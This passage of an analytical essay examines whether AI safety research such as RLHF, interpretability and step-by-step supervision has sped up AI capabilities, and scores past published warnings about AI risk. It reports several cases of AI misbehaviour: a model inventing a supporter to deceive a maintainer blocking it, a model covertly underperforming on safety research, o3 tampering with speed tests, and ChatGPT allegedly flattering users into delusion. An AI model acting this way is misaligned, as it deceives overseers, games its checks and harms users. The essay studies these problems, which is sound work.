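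An early acceleration may also grow or shrink over time. Conjecture argues that it grows, because progress is exponential and a small push at the start has large effects later. The gain in capability does grow, but later milestones don't move further and further forward. If capability doubles every year and a new method adds 10% once, every later milestone arrives about 1.7 months early, however long the growth continues. To bring the dates forward by more and more, a method would have to raise the growth rate itself, for example by drawing in investment that keeps increasing. Habryka's argument about money and competition is therefore more important to the case than the exponential curve.

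Christiano expected an early acceleration to shrink over time. In Dwarkesh Patel's late 2023 interview *Paul Christiano*, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, researchers would later make up half to two thirds of that year by catching up on the easy improvements. If the same applies in reverse, an acceleration of 1.2 months would shrink to 12 to 18 days.

The same arithmetic applies to Conjecture's worry about small contributions adding up. If a hundred people each brought AI forward by three days, together they would bring it forward by ten months. But Christiano guessed that fewer than a hundred people had done more than he had to speed AI up, and most of them presumably were not safety researchers.

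Even a correct estimate of how many weeks the work brought dangerous AI forward would not settle whether it did more harm than good. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum essay, distinguishes safety work that many people can do at once from work that must be done in sequence because each step depends on understanding the last. It argues that the sequential work limits the field's progress. On that view, extra researchers and better tools cannot make up for a lost month. Christiano believes that the important work depends on having realistic systems to experiment on, and so that a month in 2018 was worth much less than a month with models close to the dangerous level. This disagreement about how safety research makes progress probably matters more to the verdict than whether RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by four days or eight weeks.

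### What happened to the method

Companies adopted RLHF quickly after ChatGPT. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a survey of more than 250 papers, describes it as the central method for fine-tuning leading models and lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama-2, which came from four different companies. This is evidence that RLHF mattered commercially. It is weaker evidence about whether other companies would have developed RLHF on their own, because by then they had all seen it work.

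Alternatives also appeared within months. In December 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model replaces many of the human comparisons by judging answers against written principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Both built on RLHF, so they show how quickly people could improve a known method, but they are poor evidence about how soon imitation alone would have produced something as good as ChatGPT.

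RLHF's contribution is still hard to separate from that of other factors. Zhou's *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes ChatGPT's advantage over GPT-3 to a whole sequence of training steps. This is consistent with both Habryka's view that the training after the first stage made the product and Christiano's view that imitation could have achieved most of the same result.

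Since late 2024, another kind of reinforcement learning has driven much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming. Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and reward it for correct answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had learned to reason at length from such rewards alone, without human comparisons. DeepSeek still used a model of human preferences when training R1, the version it intended for users, to make its answers more helpful and less harmful.

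This shift probably lowers RLHF's share of the blame for today's most dangerous abilities. Training on checkable problems builds the programming and reasoning skills behind Claude Mythos Preview's hacking more directly than training on people's preferences does. RLHF research may still have contributed indirectly, because the early teams had to build the tools for applying reinforcement learning to large language models. Christiano himself thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place, rather than anything specific to RLHF.

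Other safety methods have had similar side effects on capabilities, and RLHF is unusual mainly in how visible its product was.

### How Christiano's view changed

In January 2023 Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would slow AI, but that a later catch-up would cancel most of the benefit. Later that year he told Patel that he guessed the acceleration caused by ChatGPT was bad on balance. He was not sure, because it had also made governments start preparing earlier. He still thought that alignment work reduced the risk of an AI takeover more than it raised that risk by speeding up AI. He had been fairly confident that RLHF would happen at some point, "so it was mostly a case of acceleration".

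He also conceded, going beyond the original dispute, that getting AI to do what its users want is part of what makes the technology work at all, so it contributes to every other harm AI can do, including helping a dictator govern without much human cooperation. In his view, someone who thought AI was bad on balance even without the danger of a takeover could reasonably oppose alignment research. He thought it would be crazy to stop alignment research first, though, since a society that wanted to slow AI down could instead restrict computing power or the training of more capable models.

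Christiano's public warnings in November 2026 were much more urgent. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the technical worry behind this, which is that training rewards an AI for getting a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and more capable systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, called RLHF a temporary band-aid.

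Christiano's example was Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test. When a human maintainer was blocking it, the model invented a supporter to argue that its request was reasonable. The model could reach the task's goal by deceiving someone, and Christiano had worried about this kind of failure before he began work on RLHF. The incident supports his old view that rewarding good-looking results would not be enough, but it does not show that RLHF caused the behaviour, since modern models also train on many tasks with automatic scoring.

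Christiano now thinks the leading companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now," Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In Patel's second interview (2026), also titled *Paul Christiano*, he argued for a pause until the companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he fears, they could not risk slowing down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Christiano said this as a private citizen, although he had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its committee overseeing safety at the company.

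The demand is somewhat ironic, since RLHF was itself an improvement in algorithms, but it does not contradict his defence. He had always held that delay is worth more when the danger is near, and he now thinks the danger is nearer. In 2019, while OpenAI was first applying RLHF to language models, he put the chance of what he called crazy AI at about 10% by 2030. He now sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. A few weeks of acceleration seemed minor under the first forecast, but under the second the companies lose weeks they could have spent securing their models.

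## Can safety research be told apart from research that makes AI more capable?

The dispute over RLHF is about *capability spillover*, the general gain in AI capabilities from research meant to make AI safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities" and proposes a way to detect them.

Suppose a team wants an image-recognition model to flag unfamiliar objects so that a person can take over. The team could improve this skill alone, or it could improve the model overall, which would probably make it flag more unfamiliar objects too. Either approach would raise the safety score, but the second would also make AI more capable. That can help or harm safety, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage.

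Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report how much a method changes both the safety score and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at labelling photographs. They think safety research should improve safety more than general progress would have anyway. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general ability unchanged.

Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by stating its confidence more accurately (*calibration*), or by saying what it holds to be true (*honesty*). Nearly all AI research already tries to make models know more, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also doubt training on human preferences, which may make models more capable because people prefer smarter ones.

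Christiano argued that researchers must sometimes build useful systems before they can study the harder safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected safety problems can be studied without first making AI more capable, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities work to others.

### A checklist for authors

Their paper includes a 15-question checklist for authors to complete. The first eight questions ask how the work might prevent a catastrophe, how fragile the results are, and whether companies would have to give up performance to use them. The next six are about spillover:

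- how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities;
- one way in which it could speed up capabilities or bring catastrophic risks closer;
- whether it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on;
- whether it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or helpfulness;
- whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the same skill;
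- whether it improves safety by way of improving capabilities.

Authors answer the first two in writing and the other four by ticking a box. The final question is about any remaining uncertainties. The request for one way the work could do harm is the most useful for studying foresight, because it makes authors argue against their own work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed the checklist for several existing papers, and their answers show how much it leaves to judgment. One paper, which they had co-written, tested whether AI agents behave morally in 25 text adventure games. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team had made a popular software library run GPT-2 faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledged in the checklist that this contributes to capabilities research, but they left the box for general goals empty because other tools already gave similar speedups. The argument that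 others would have done it anyway also appears in the RLHF dispute, but it is more convincing here because the other tools already existed.

### What authors predicted

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were the most willing to admit that their research could be dangerous. They studied RLHF with several teachers who each know different things. In simulations, sending each question to the teacher who knew most about it raised a walking robot's average score from 259 to 890. In their checklist, they warn that better models of human preferences could improve the most advanced systems, bring dangerous AI closer and let less expert people train models for harmful ends. They expected such work to reduce risk on balance but were not certain.

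In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) replaced the reinforcement learning in RLHF with a simpler method, in which the model writes a batch of answers, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on that. It raised the reward in 85% of training runs, compared with 15% for ordinary RLHF. In the paper's checklist, they report no significant change in capabilities and a significant gain in safety. They also warn that an easier method could spread beyond the large companies, make chatbots more usable and draw more hype and investment into AI.

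In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Zou, Phan and colleagues wrote in *Representation Engineering* (2023) that this was "not improving general capabilities in any broad way", because the underlying model stays fixed. The risk they named was that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI.

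The expected harm is small in two other checklists. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a largely conceptual paper, says it would speed up AI only in the way any good model of society might. *HarmBench* (2024), which provides tests of whether attackers can make a model misbehave, describes a more specific risk but says the safety benefits outweigh it.

These predictions are hard to score because none includes a date or an amount, and companies rarely list every paper behind a product. Daniels-Koch and Freedman were right about preference models in general, since companies went on to use them in their leading chatbots, but that is little evidence of what their own experiment with four simulated teachers contributed. Chatbot use and investment also grew after 2023, as Mukobi and colleagues feared, but ChatGPT had already started that growth.

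In all five checklists, the authors conclude that their work favours safety. This is weak evidence that it does, since authors who concluded the opposite might have dropped the project or left out the checklist.

### Measuring the overlap

A more objective approach is to check whether safety tests measure anything that capability tests do not. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for dozens of models. The title is the paper's term for presenting general improvements in capability as safety advances.

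They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of mathematics, science, language and common sense. They then combined each model's 12 scores into a single capabilities score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means they are in reverse order. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, two ordinary ability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlated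 at 81.5%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Accurate answers with well-judged confidence | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
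| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | States confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

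Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Results differed even within one subject. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of ethics, but they were also more likely to flatter the user. Two measures of calibration gave opposite results because one of them, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy.

### What a correlation can prove

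A high correlation shows that a company can probably raise its safety score just by training a larger model, but some methods may raise the score without making models more capable. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score can be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, even though it is misleading for comparing different models.

This matters for the prediction in *Representation Engineering*'s checklist, because one of the paper's main results was a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, and *Safetywashing* later found that scores on that benchmark closely track capability. That correlation comes from comparing different models, whereas Zou and colleagues improved the answers of a fixed model, so it does not refute the prediction. But a model that gives more correct answers is more useful, so whether the gain counts as spillover depends on how "broad"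 is interpreted.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't prove that a benchmark is a good safety test either, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero. WMDP's strongly negative correlations follow almost directly from its design, because it gives lower scores for dangerous knowledge and more capable models know more in general.

The sample is also small. With only 26 models, the 33% figure for Discrim-Eval is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to above 60%, and the uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models are related. The high figures are less uncertain. All the figures predate the models that companies trained specifically to reason, so the pattern may have changed since.

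Ren and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks will track capability. They support this by giving plausible arguments on both sides of each question. They did not score earlier forecasts, such as those in a 2022 forum post in which Hendrycks and a co-author judged how general progress would affect each main area of safety research.

Several of those judgments agree with the later measurements. According to the post, general progress would help moral decision-making and make power-seeking worse, and there was little evidence that it made models more honest. The post also warned against the Brier score for the reason *Safetywashing* later gave. Its claim that general progress barely helps models withstand attacks was right for attacks that a computer optimises against the model, but wrong for older tests built from fixed collections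 of difficult examples, where correlations reached 98%.

The forecasts did better than the criticism of verbal arguments would suggest. The test is imperfect, though, because Hendrycks worked on both the forecasts and the measurements, and at least the point about the Brier score was based on earlier research.

Ren and colleagues also explain why some research is wrongly labeled as safety research. People tend to apply the label to anything a safety team publishes, companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. The subject of the research can also affect how well an AI model does it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts.

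### From interpretability to new architectures

*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a model. The 2022 forum post said that this research "currently is not having any impact on capabilities research", though it acknowledged that broader attempts to understand models might. By the end of that year, at least one piece of interpretability research had influenced capabilities research.

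Anthropic had published research on *induction heads*, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. The designers of a new architecture built a test of this ability. Most language models rely on *attention*, which compares every word with every other, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much work. *State space models* need only about 13 times as much work to go from 1,000 words to 10,000, but they were worse at language.

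*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) describes how researchers investigated why state space models did worse than attention on language. They gave small models a string of symbols in which a special marker appeared twice, and tested whether the models could recall which symbol had followed it the first time. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%, where guessing would give 5%. The researchers then built H3, a new component that also scored 100%, and reported that what they had learned led to better results on real language.

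The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points out that the papers on H3 and Hyena, an architecture that built on H3, both name Anthropic's work as an inspiration. *Zoology* (2023), another paper on efficient language models, cites Anthropic's work and both of these papers. These citations are good evidence that a finding about existing models influenced the design of new ones.

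One commenter on the forum post knew of several older cases in which designers had credited interpretability, but knew of none that had contributed to the best models of the time. The commenter thought that nearly all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks are eventually outperformed by methods that simply use more computing power.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, takes a more favourable view of the practical results, arguing that close study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The essay cites these improvements in defence of interpretability research, but anyone worried that such research makes AI more capable would count them against it.

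The safety benefits were also modest. Two participants in the forum discussion agreed that attempts to reverse-engineer networks in detail had not yet done anything particularly impressive for safety. Participants also mentioned steering a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity, which is close to what Zou and colleagues did.

### Should researchers publish interpretability findings?

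H3 was one of the reasons for a debate in 2023 about whether interpretability researchers should keep some findings to themselves. Critics of publishing mainly argued that even a finding equally useful for capabilities and alignment would mostly advance capabilities, because anyone can use a public finding, far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities are easier to improve.

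One critic wanted researchers to focus on the values inside models, because any use of the results would probably be for alignment. A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* thought invitation-only workshops were a better way to attract good people to the field than open publication.

One commenter, who took no side on the main question, replied that the argument about ease can support the opposite conclusion. Capabilities researchers who already have many ways to make progress may gain little from one more, while alignment researchers with no workable approach may gain a great deal. The commenter also thought that narrowly targeted research would miss problems nobody had thought to look for. Another participant argued that interpretability was still far from being dangerous, that a thriving academic field would be very valuable, and that barriers to sharing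 work would badly damage it. On this view, persuading capabilities researchers to study interpretability instead would improve safety.

Neither side had a measure of how much each group gained from a typical finding. A critic observed that more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, but that count is weak evidence of the gains because few of the improvements lasted.

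A more moderate view, from another comment on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, was that researchers should, like some nuclear physicists, hold back a finding they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, but that interpretability research in general needs no special caution. This rule avoids holding back a whole field because of a few risky results, but it would probably not have stopped the work on induction heads. A reviewer would have had to guess in advance that a description of how existing models copy text would be used to test designs for a rival architecture.

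### Step-by-step supervision

In step-by-step supervision, a person or another model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Safety researchers are interested in this method because people may be able to check the steps of an argument even when the conclusion is too hard to judge directly. It also interests researchers who want models to be better at mathematics. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that training on each step gave better results on mathematics problems than training on final answers, and presented the method as good for alignment too.

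Safety gains and capability gains were hard to separate from the start. The term "scalable oversight" originally meant supervising systems whose work people cannot fully understand, but Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers were increasingly using it for step-by-step feedback and improving models' mathematics. Scores on two tests used in oversight experiments, GPQA and QuALITY, were so closely tied to capability that researchers could not tell from a higher score whether supervision itself had improved.

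The same paper describes an argument for expecting the spillover. According to this argument, developers of very advanced AI will need better feedback than ordinary people can give, so research on oversight removes an obstacle they would meet later. Ren and colleagues list it among "dubious intuitive arguments", although they agree that the existing tests mostly measure capability.

DeepSeek's model learned to reason without anyone judging its individual steps, so it is easy to exaggerate the connection between research on step-by-step supervision and reasoning models such as o1. That research may still have encouraged companies to train models on mathematical reasoning. It is better evidence that safety and capability can improve together than that safety researchers caused the later reasoning models.

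### Tests that become targets

A good test of a dangerous ability also gives developers something to train towards. WMDP, for example, is a set of questions about biological, chemical and computer security, meant to show whether developers have removed hazardous knowledge from a model. Someone who wanted a model to gain that knowledge could use the same questions to check its progress. Proving that anyone had done so would require training records, which companies seldom publish.

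The checklist in *HarmBench* describes a milder problem. Tools for finding weaknesses in a model's defences could also help researchers find its failures on ordinary tasks. Fixing those failures would make AI more reliable and give companies a stronger reason to let it work on its own. The safety benefit is easier to document in this case. Ren and colleagues used *HarmBench*'s 410 harmful behaviours to measure how well models resist *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards. More capable models were no better at resisting them, so these tests measure something that general progress does not improve.

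Other tests have moved away from their original purpose without anyone seeking a dangerous ability. GPQA was meant to provide difficult questions for experiments on supervising AI, but Ren and colleagues class it as a capabilities benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of ambiguous questions that a model may answer by relying on stereotypes. A second set, included for comparison, gives enough information to answer correctly. Scores on the second set mostly reflect reading ability and have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a measure of safety.

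BBQ clearly stated the purpose of the second set. Early research on robustness to corrupted images likewise used scores that corrected for a model's general ability, but later researchers gradually moved away from the correction. Authors can explain the proper use of a test when they publish it, but they have little control over how others use it.

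## Which published warnings about AI came true?

Three well-known warnings about AI are detailed enough to compare with later events, unlike most predictions in safety checklists. A 2016 paper warned about accidents involving AI systems, and reports from 2018 and 2023 warned about misuse.

### The view from 2018

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years (by early 2023). They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, allow new ones, and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They described 19 kinds of misuse, some with a short story, and cautioned that these were not "definitive forecasts". At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI.

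Much of the later evidence comes from Bengio and colleagues, who drew on company threat reports, incident databases and experiments up to early 2026.

| Scenario from 2018 | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes personalised messages that trick people into clicking | Security companies reported growing use by attackers in 2024 | Hit |
| Someone fakes a video of a political leader | In 2022 a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender | Hit |
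| AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of exploits | Claude Mythos Preview did both on a large scale in 2026 | Hit |
| AI automates much of the work of hacking | In November 2025 an AI company reported an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work | Hit |
| Propagandists send voters in swing districts personalised messages | Propagandists use AI, but the scenario sets no scale or effect to check | Too vague to score |
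| Ransomware with AI-found exploits infects hundreds of millions of devices | No known case | False alarm so far |
| A bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a government minister | No known case | False alarm so far |

Most of the predictions about cyberattacks that came true did so late, since the best evidence dates from 2024 and after. Strictly speaking, the forecast's five-year limit applied to the technology and not to its misuse, which makes the forecast easier to defend but also harder to test. In a survey that Brundage and colleagues cite, 62% of attendees at a security conference thought attackers would use AI within twelve months. That was probably too early, though attackers could have used AI without anyone noticing.

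The two false alarms in the table come from the most detailed stories. In one, criminals keep updating their ransomware with new exploits and extort 300 euros each from tens of millions of people. The PHP scare of October 2026 resembled this story in some ways, but defenders acted first. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, AI had mostly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger and had not created new kinds. That fits the least dramatic of the 2018 predictions, that AI would expand existing threats.

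The 2018 forecast about fake voices was also good. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. In a later study, listeners mistook AI copies of voices for the real speakers 80% of the time. Scammers now use such copies to pose as relatives or company executives.

The report was right about the technology of fake video but largely wrong about who its victims would be. Its scenarios include fake videos of state leaders and impostors in video calls, but not sexual images made without the subject's consent. By one estimate, 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and they overwhelmingly target women and girls. In a survey across ten countries, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made deepfake intimate images of them. The omission is odd because such videos had begun to circulate online a few months before the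 report came out.

Nobody knows how common most of these harms are. In a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen considerably since 2021. Such counts also rise when people pay more attention to a problem, and they leave out victims who are too embarrassed to come forward. They can show that a predicted harm exists, but not how large it is.

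### Propaganda

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, asked how language models would change covert campaigns to sway public opinion, a question they had discussed with 30 experts in October 2021. Their one "high confidence judgment" was that language models would be useful for such campaigns. This came true, as AI companies have since caught propagandists using their models. The judgment deserves only modest credit, because it had no deadline and a few campaigns were enough to confirm it.

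Their more specific predictions are harder to mark:

- **Larger campaigns.** They expected automatic writing to make propaganda easier to produce in bulk. Security companies and government agencies report that propagandists now use AI for this, so it is a hit.
- **More persuasive messages.** In an experiment with more than 8,000 people, AI-written propaganda raised agreement with its claims by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. That makes AI roughly as persuasive as the people it might replace, which is a hit only for propagandists who used to write badly.
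- **Campaigns that are harder to discover.** Investigators often recognise a campaign because many accounts post the same text, and a language model can word every post differently. This prediction is nearly impossible to score, because the campaigns that would best confirm it are the ones nobody has found.

The feared effect on the public has not appeared so far. AI companies that investigated campaigns found little evidence that people widely shared the material, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure could be too low, since good AI text is hard to recognise. But a small effect is also plausible, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. AI text doesn't supply distribution or a receptive audience, both of which Goldstein and colleagues had listed among the things a propagandist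 needs.

One open question in the report was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become available to the public. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months before the report appeared.

### Reward gaming

The warning that has held up best is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described five ways AI systems might cause accidents. One is reward hacking, also called reward gaming, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess, and so could close its eyes instead of cleaning. If it earned points for each mess it cleaned up, it might make messes on purpose.

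The problem arises because developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 30% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests always passes. Once the system finds the trick, training will favour it, because it passes more often and every pass gets the same score.

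Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity", and gave several reasons. A complicated system offers more loopholes, much as a long computer program contains more bugs. A reward that comes from another trained model, as it does in RLHF, may be far too high in unusual cases. A measure that normally tracks success can also stop doing so when a system strongly optimizes for it. For instance, a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

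In 2016 the known cases were mostly curiosities. A program meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing systems had won by exploiting glitches. Later that year OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat kept circling to hit the same few targets and never finished the race.

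By 2025 leading language models were gaming tests of practical programming. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3, when told to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with how the test measured speed. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. The supporter that Mythos 5 invented in AISI's July 2026 test may be a more serious example. Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper, now cites it when warning of an AI takeover.

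This warning clearly came true, though in 2016 a reasonable person could have expected the problem to fade as AI systems became better at understanding what people mean. The o3 result suggests that a model can understand an instruction and still pursue the score instead. The "more common" part of the warning is harder to check. A fair count would need the same tests on many generations of models, and companies also train their models not to cheat, so the rate may fall from one model to the next.

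After publishing the warning, Amodei, Christiano and their co-author John Schulman all helped develop RLHF, which relies on the kind of learned reward they had described as vulnerable. They had wanted more people to study the problem and had listed experiments that could begin at once. They had never said that people should avoid such research.

### Why broad warnings do better

Goldstein and Sastry distinguish three stages, in which a misuse is first plausible, then shown to work well, and finally observed in practice. The pattern in these results arises because plausibility is the easiest to show. A tester needs to make the system do the harmful thing, or something close to it, only once.

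A broad warning is more likely to come true than a detailed scenario because it needs only one of many scenarios to happen. A detailed scenario must pass all three stages with a particular method and victim. Suppose a report lists 20 possible misuses, each with an independent 10% chance of happening within five years. The chance that at least one happens, which would make the general warning true, is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

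Broad warnings can still be useful. A bank that read the 2018 report had good reason to prepare for better phishing, whichever scenario came true. But broad warnings give little help to a reviewer deciding about a single project, because almost any improvement in language models makes phishing easier. The prediction about reward gaming was more useful because it specified the cause. Anyone planning to train a system on an imperfect score could have used it without knowing which loophole the system would find.

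### Delusion and self-harm

In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to commit suicide (AsiaOne, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack.

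These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what part a chatbot played in any one death. Beyond the lawsuits, Bengio and colleagues cite cases of users who became emotionally dependent on chatbots, developed delusions or took their own lives after long conversations, though investigations were continuing.

The best-known early lists of AI risks did not mention that a chatbot's flattery can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Brundage and colleagues left out unintended harm. They did foresee chatbots gaining people's trust through long conversations, but only as a tool for criminals. OpenAI's list of worries about GPT-2 also concentrated on misuse. Amodei and colleagues came closer to the cause when they warned that designers would have to rely on easily measured signals, such as whether the user seems happy. A chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn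 to flatter them.

Other researchers predicted that chatbots could distort users' thinking. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks, including that people would treat humanlike systems as human and rely on them in unsafe ways. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might bring on delusions in people prone to psychosis. His warning was specific and came before most of the reported cases of such delusions, so it seems to count as a correct prediction.

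Some people therefore did foresee the problem, and the main failure was that their warnings got too little attention. Bengio and colleagues describe a recent shift in research on manipulation, from misleading content broadcast to many people towards flattery and emotional exploitation. Before that shift, someone deciding what to worry about would probably have read much more about propaganda than about either of these, though the measured effects of propaganda have been small so far.

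Social media was also a precedent, because its companies had already built products to hold people's attention. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

Standard tests were unlikely to reveal the danger. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

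### What researchers foresee in their own work

In 2020 the NeurIPS conference required authors to describe the possible effects of their research on society. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, analysed a sample of 300 statements and found that authors wrote about topics such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898. Both studies came too early to compare the statements with what happened next. Someone could now make that comparison, which would be a valuable test because the statements all date from one year and come from the people who knew the work best.

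NeurIPS later changed the requirement to a checklist. Researchers interviewed for *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) called such statements "superficial". One pointed out that people should think about consequences while designing a study, but the statements make them do so while writing the paper.

Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, about half of whom worked mainly on AI. All 20 said researchers should consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen some result from their own work. None looked for such consequences as a regular part of their research, and four said they spent no time on it at all.

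Some researchers relied on the ethics boards that approve studies of human subjects to catch possible harms, although US rules bar those boards from considering effects on society at large. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that too few people would use their work for it to matter. One language researcher reasoned that anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news probably would not choose the research team's model. Another researcher put a prototype online expecting little interest, but the public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

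Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that researchers miss many consequences because they don't look for them, rather than because they can't foresee them. After noticing a consequence, 13 of the interviewees changed something about their research, and three of those dropped a project or an idea.

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that used AI to design medicines and steer the designs away from toxic molecules. Its scientists wrote that they had never thought about how someone could misuse their technology until a Swiss security conference invited them to speak on the subject. When they tried it on a computer, a trivial change made the same tool look for toxic molecules. They did not make any of the substances, so they showed that the misuse was plausible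 but did not show that a criminal could carry it out.

The scientists were experts on toxicity and already knew enough to see the danger, but nothing had prompted them to ask how their work could be misused. Asking takes little effort, but it will not catch every danger. One of the computer scientists told Do and colleagues that it is extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong before seeing a system in use. Asking will also produce false alarms, since a determined team can think of a misuse for almost anything.

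### Two warnings without a verdict

Some of the most serious warnings are about abilities or designs whose consequences have not yet appeared. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that should trigger strong safeguards if a model acquires them. One is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The fear is that AI would then improve faster than people could make it safe.

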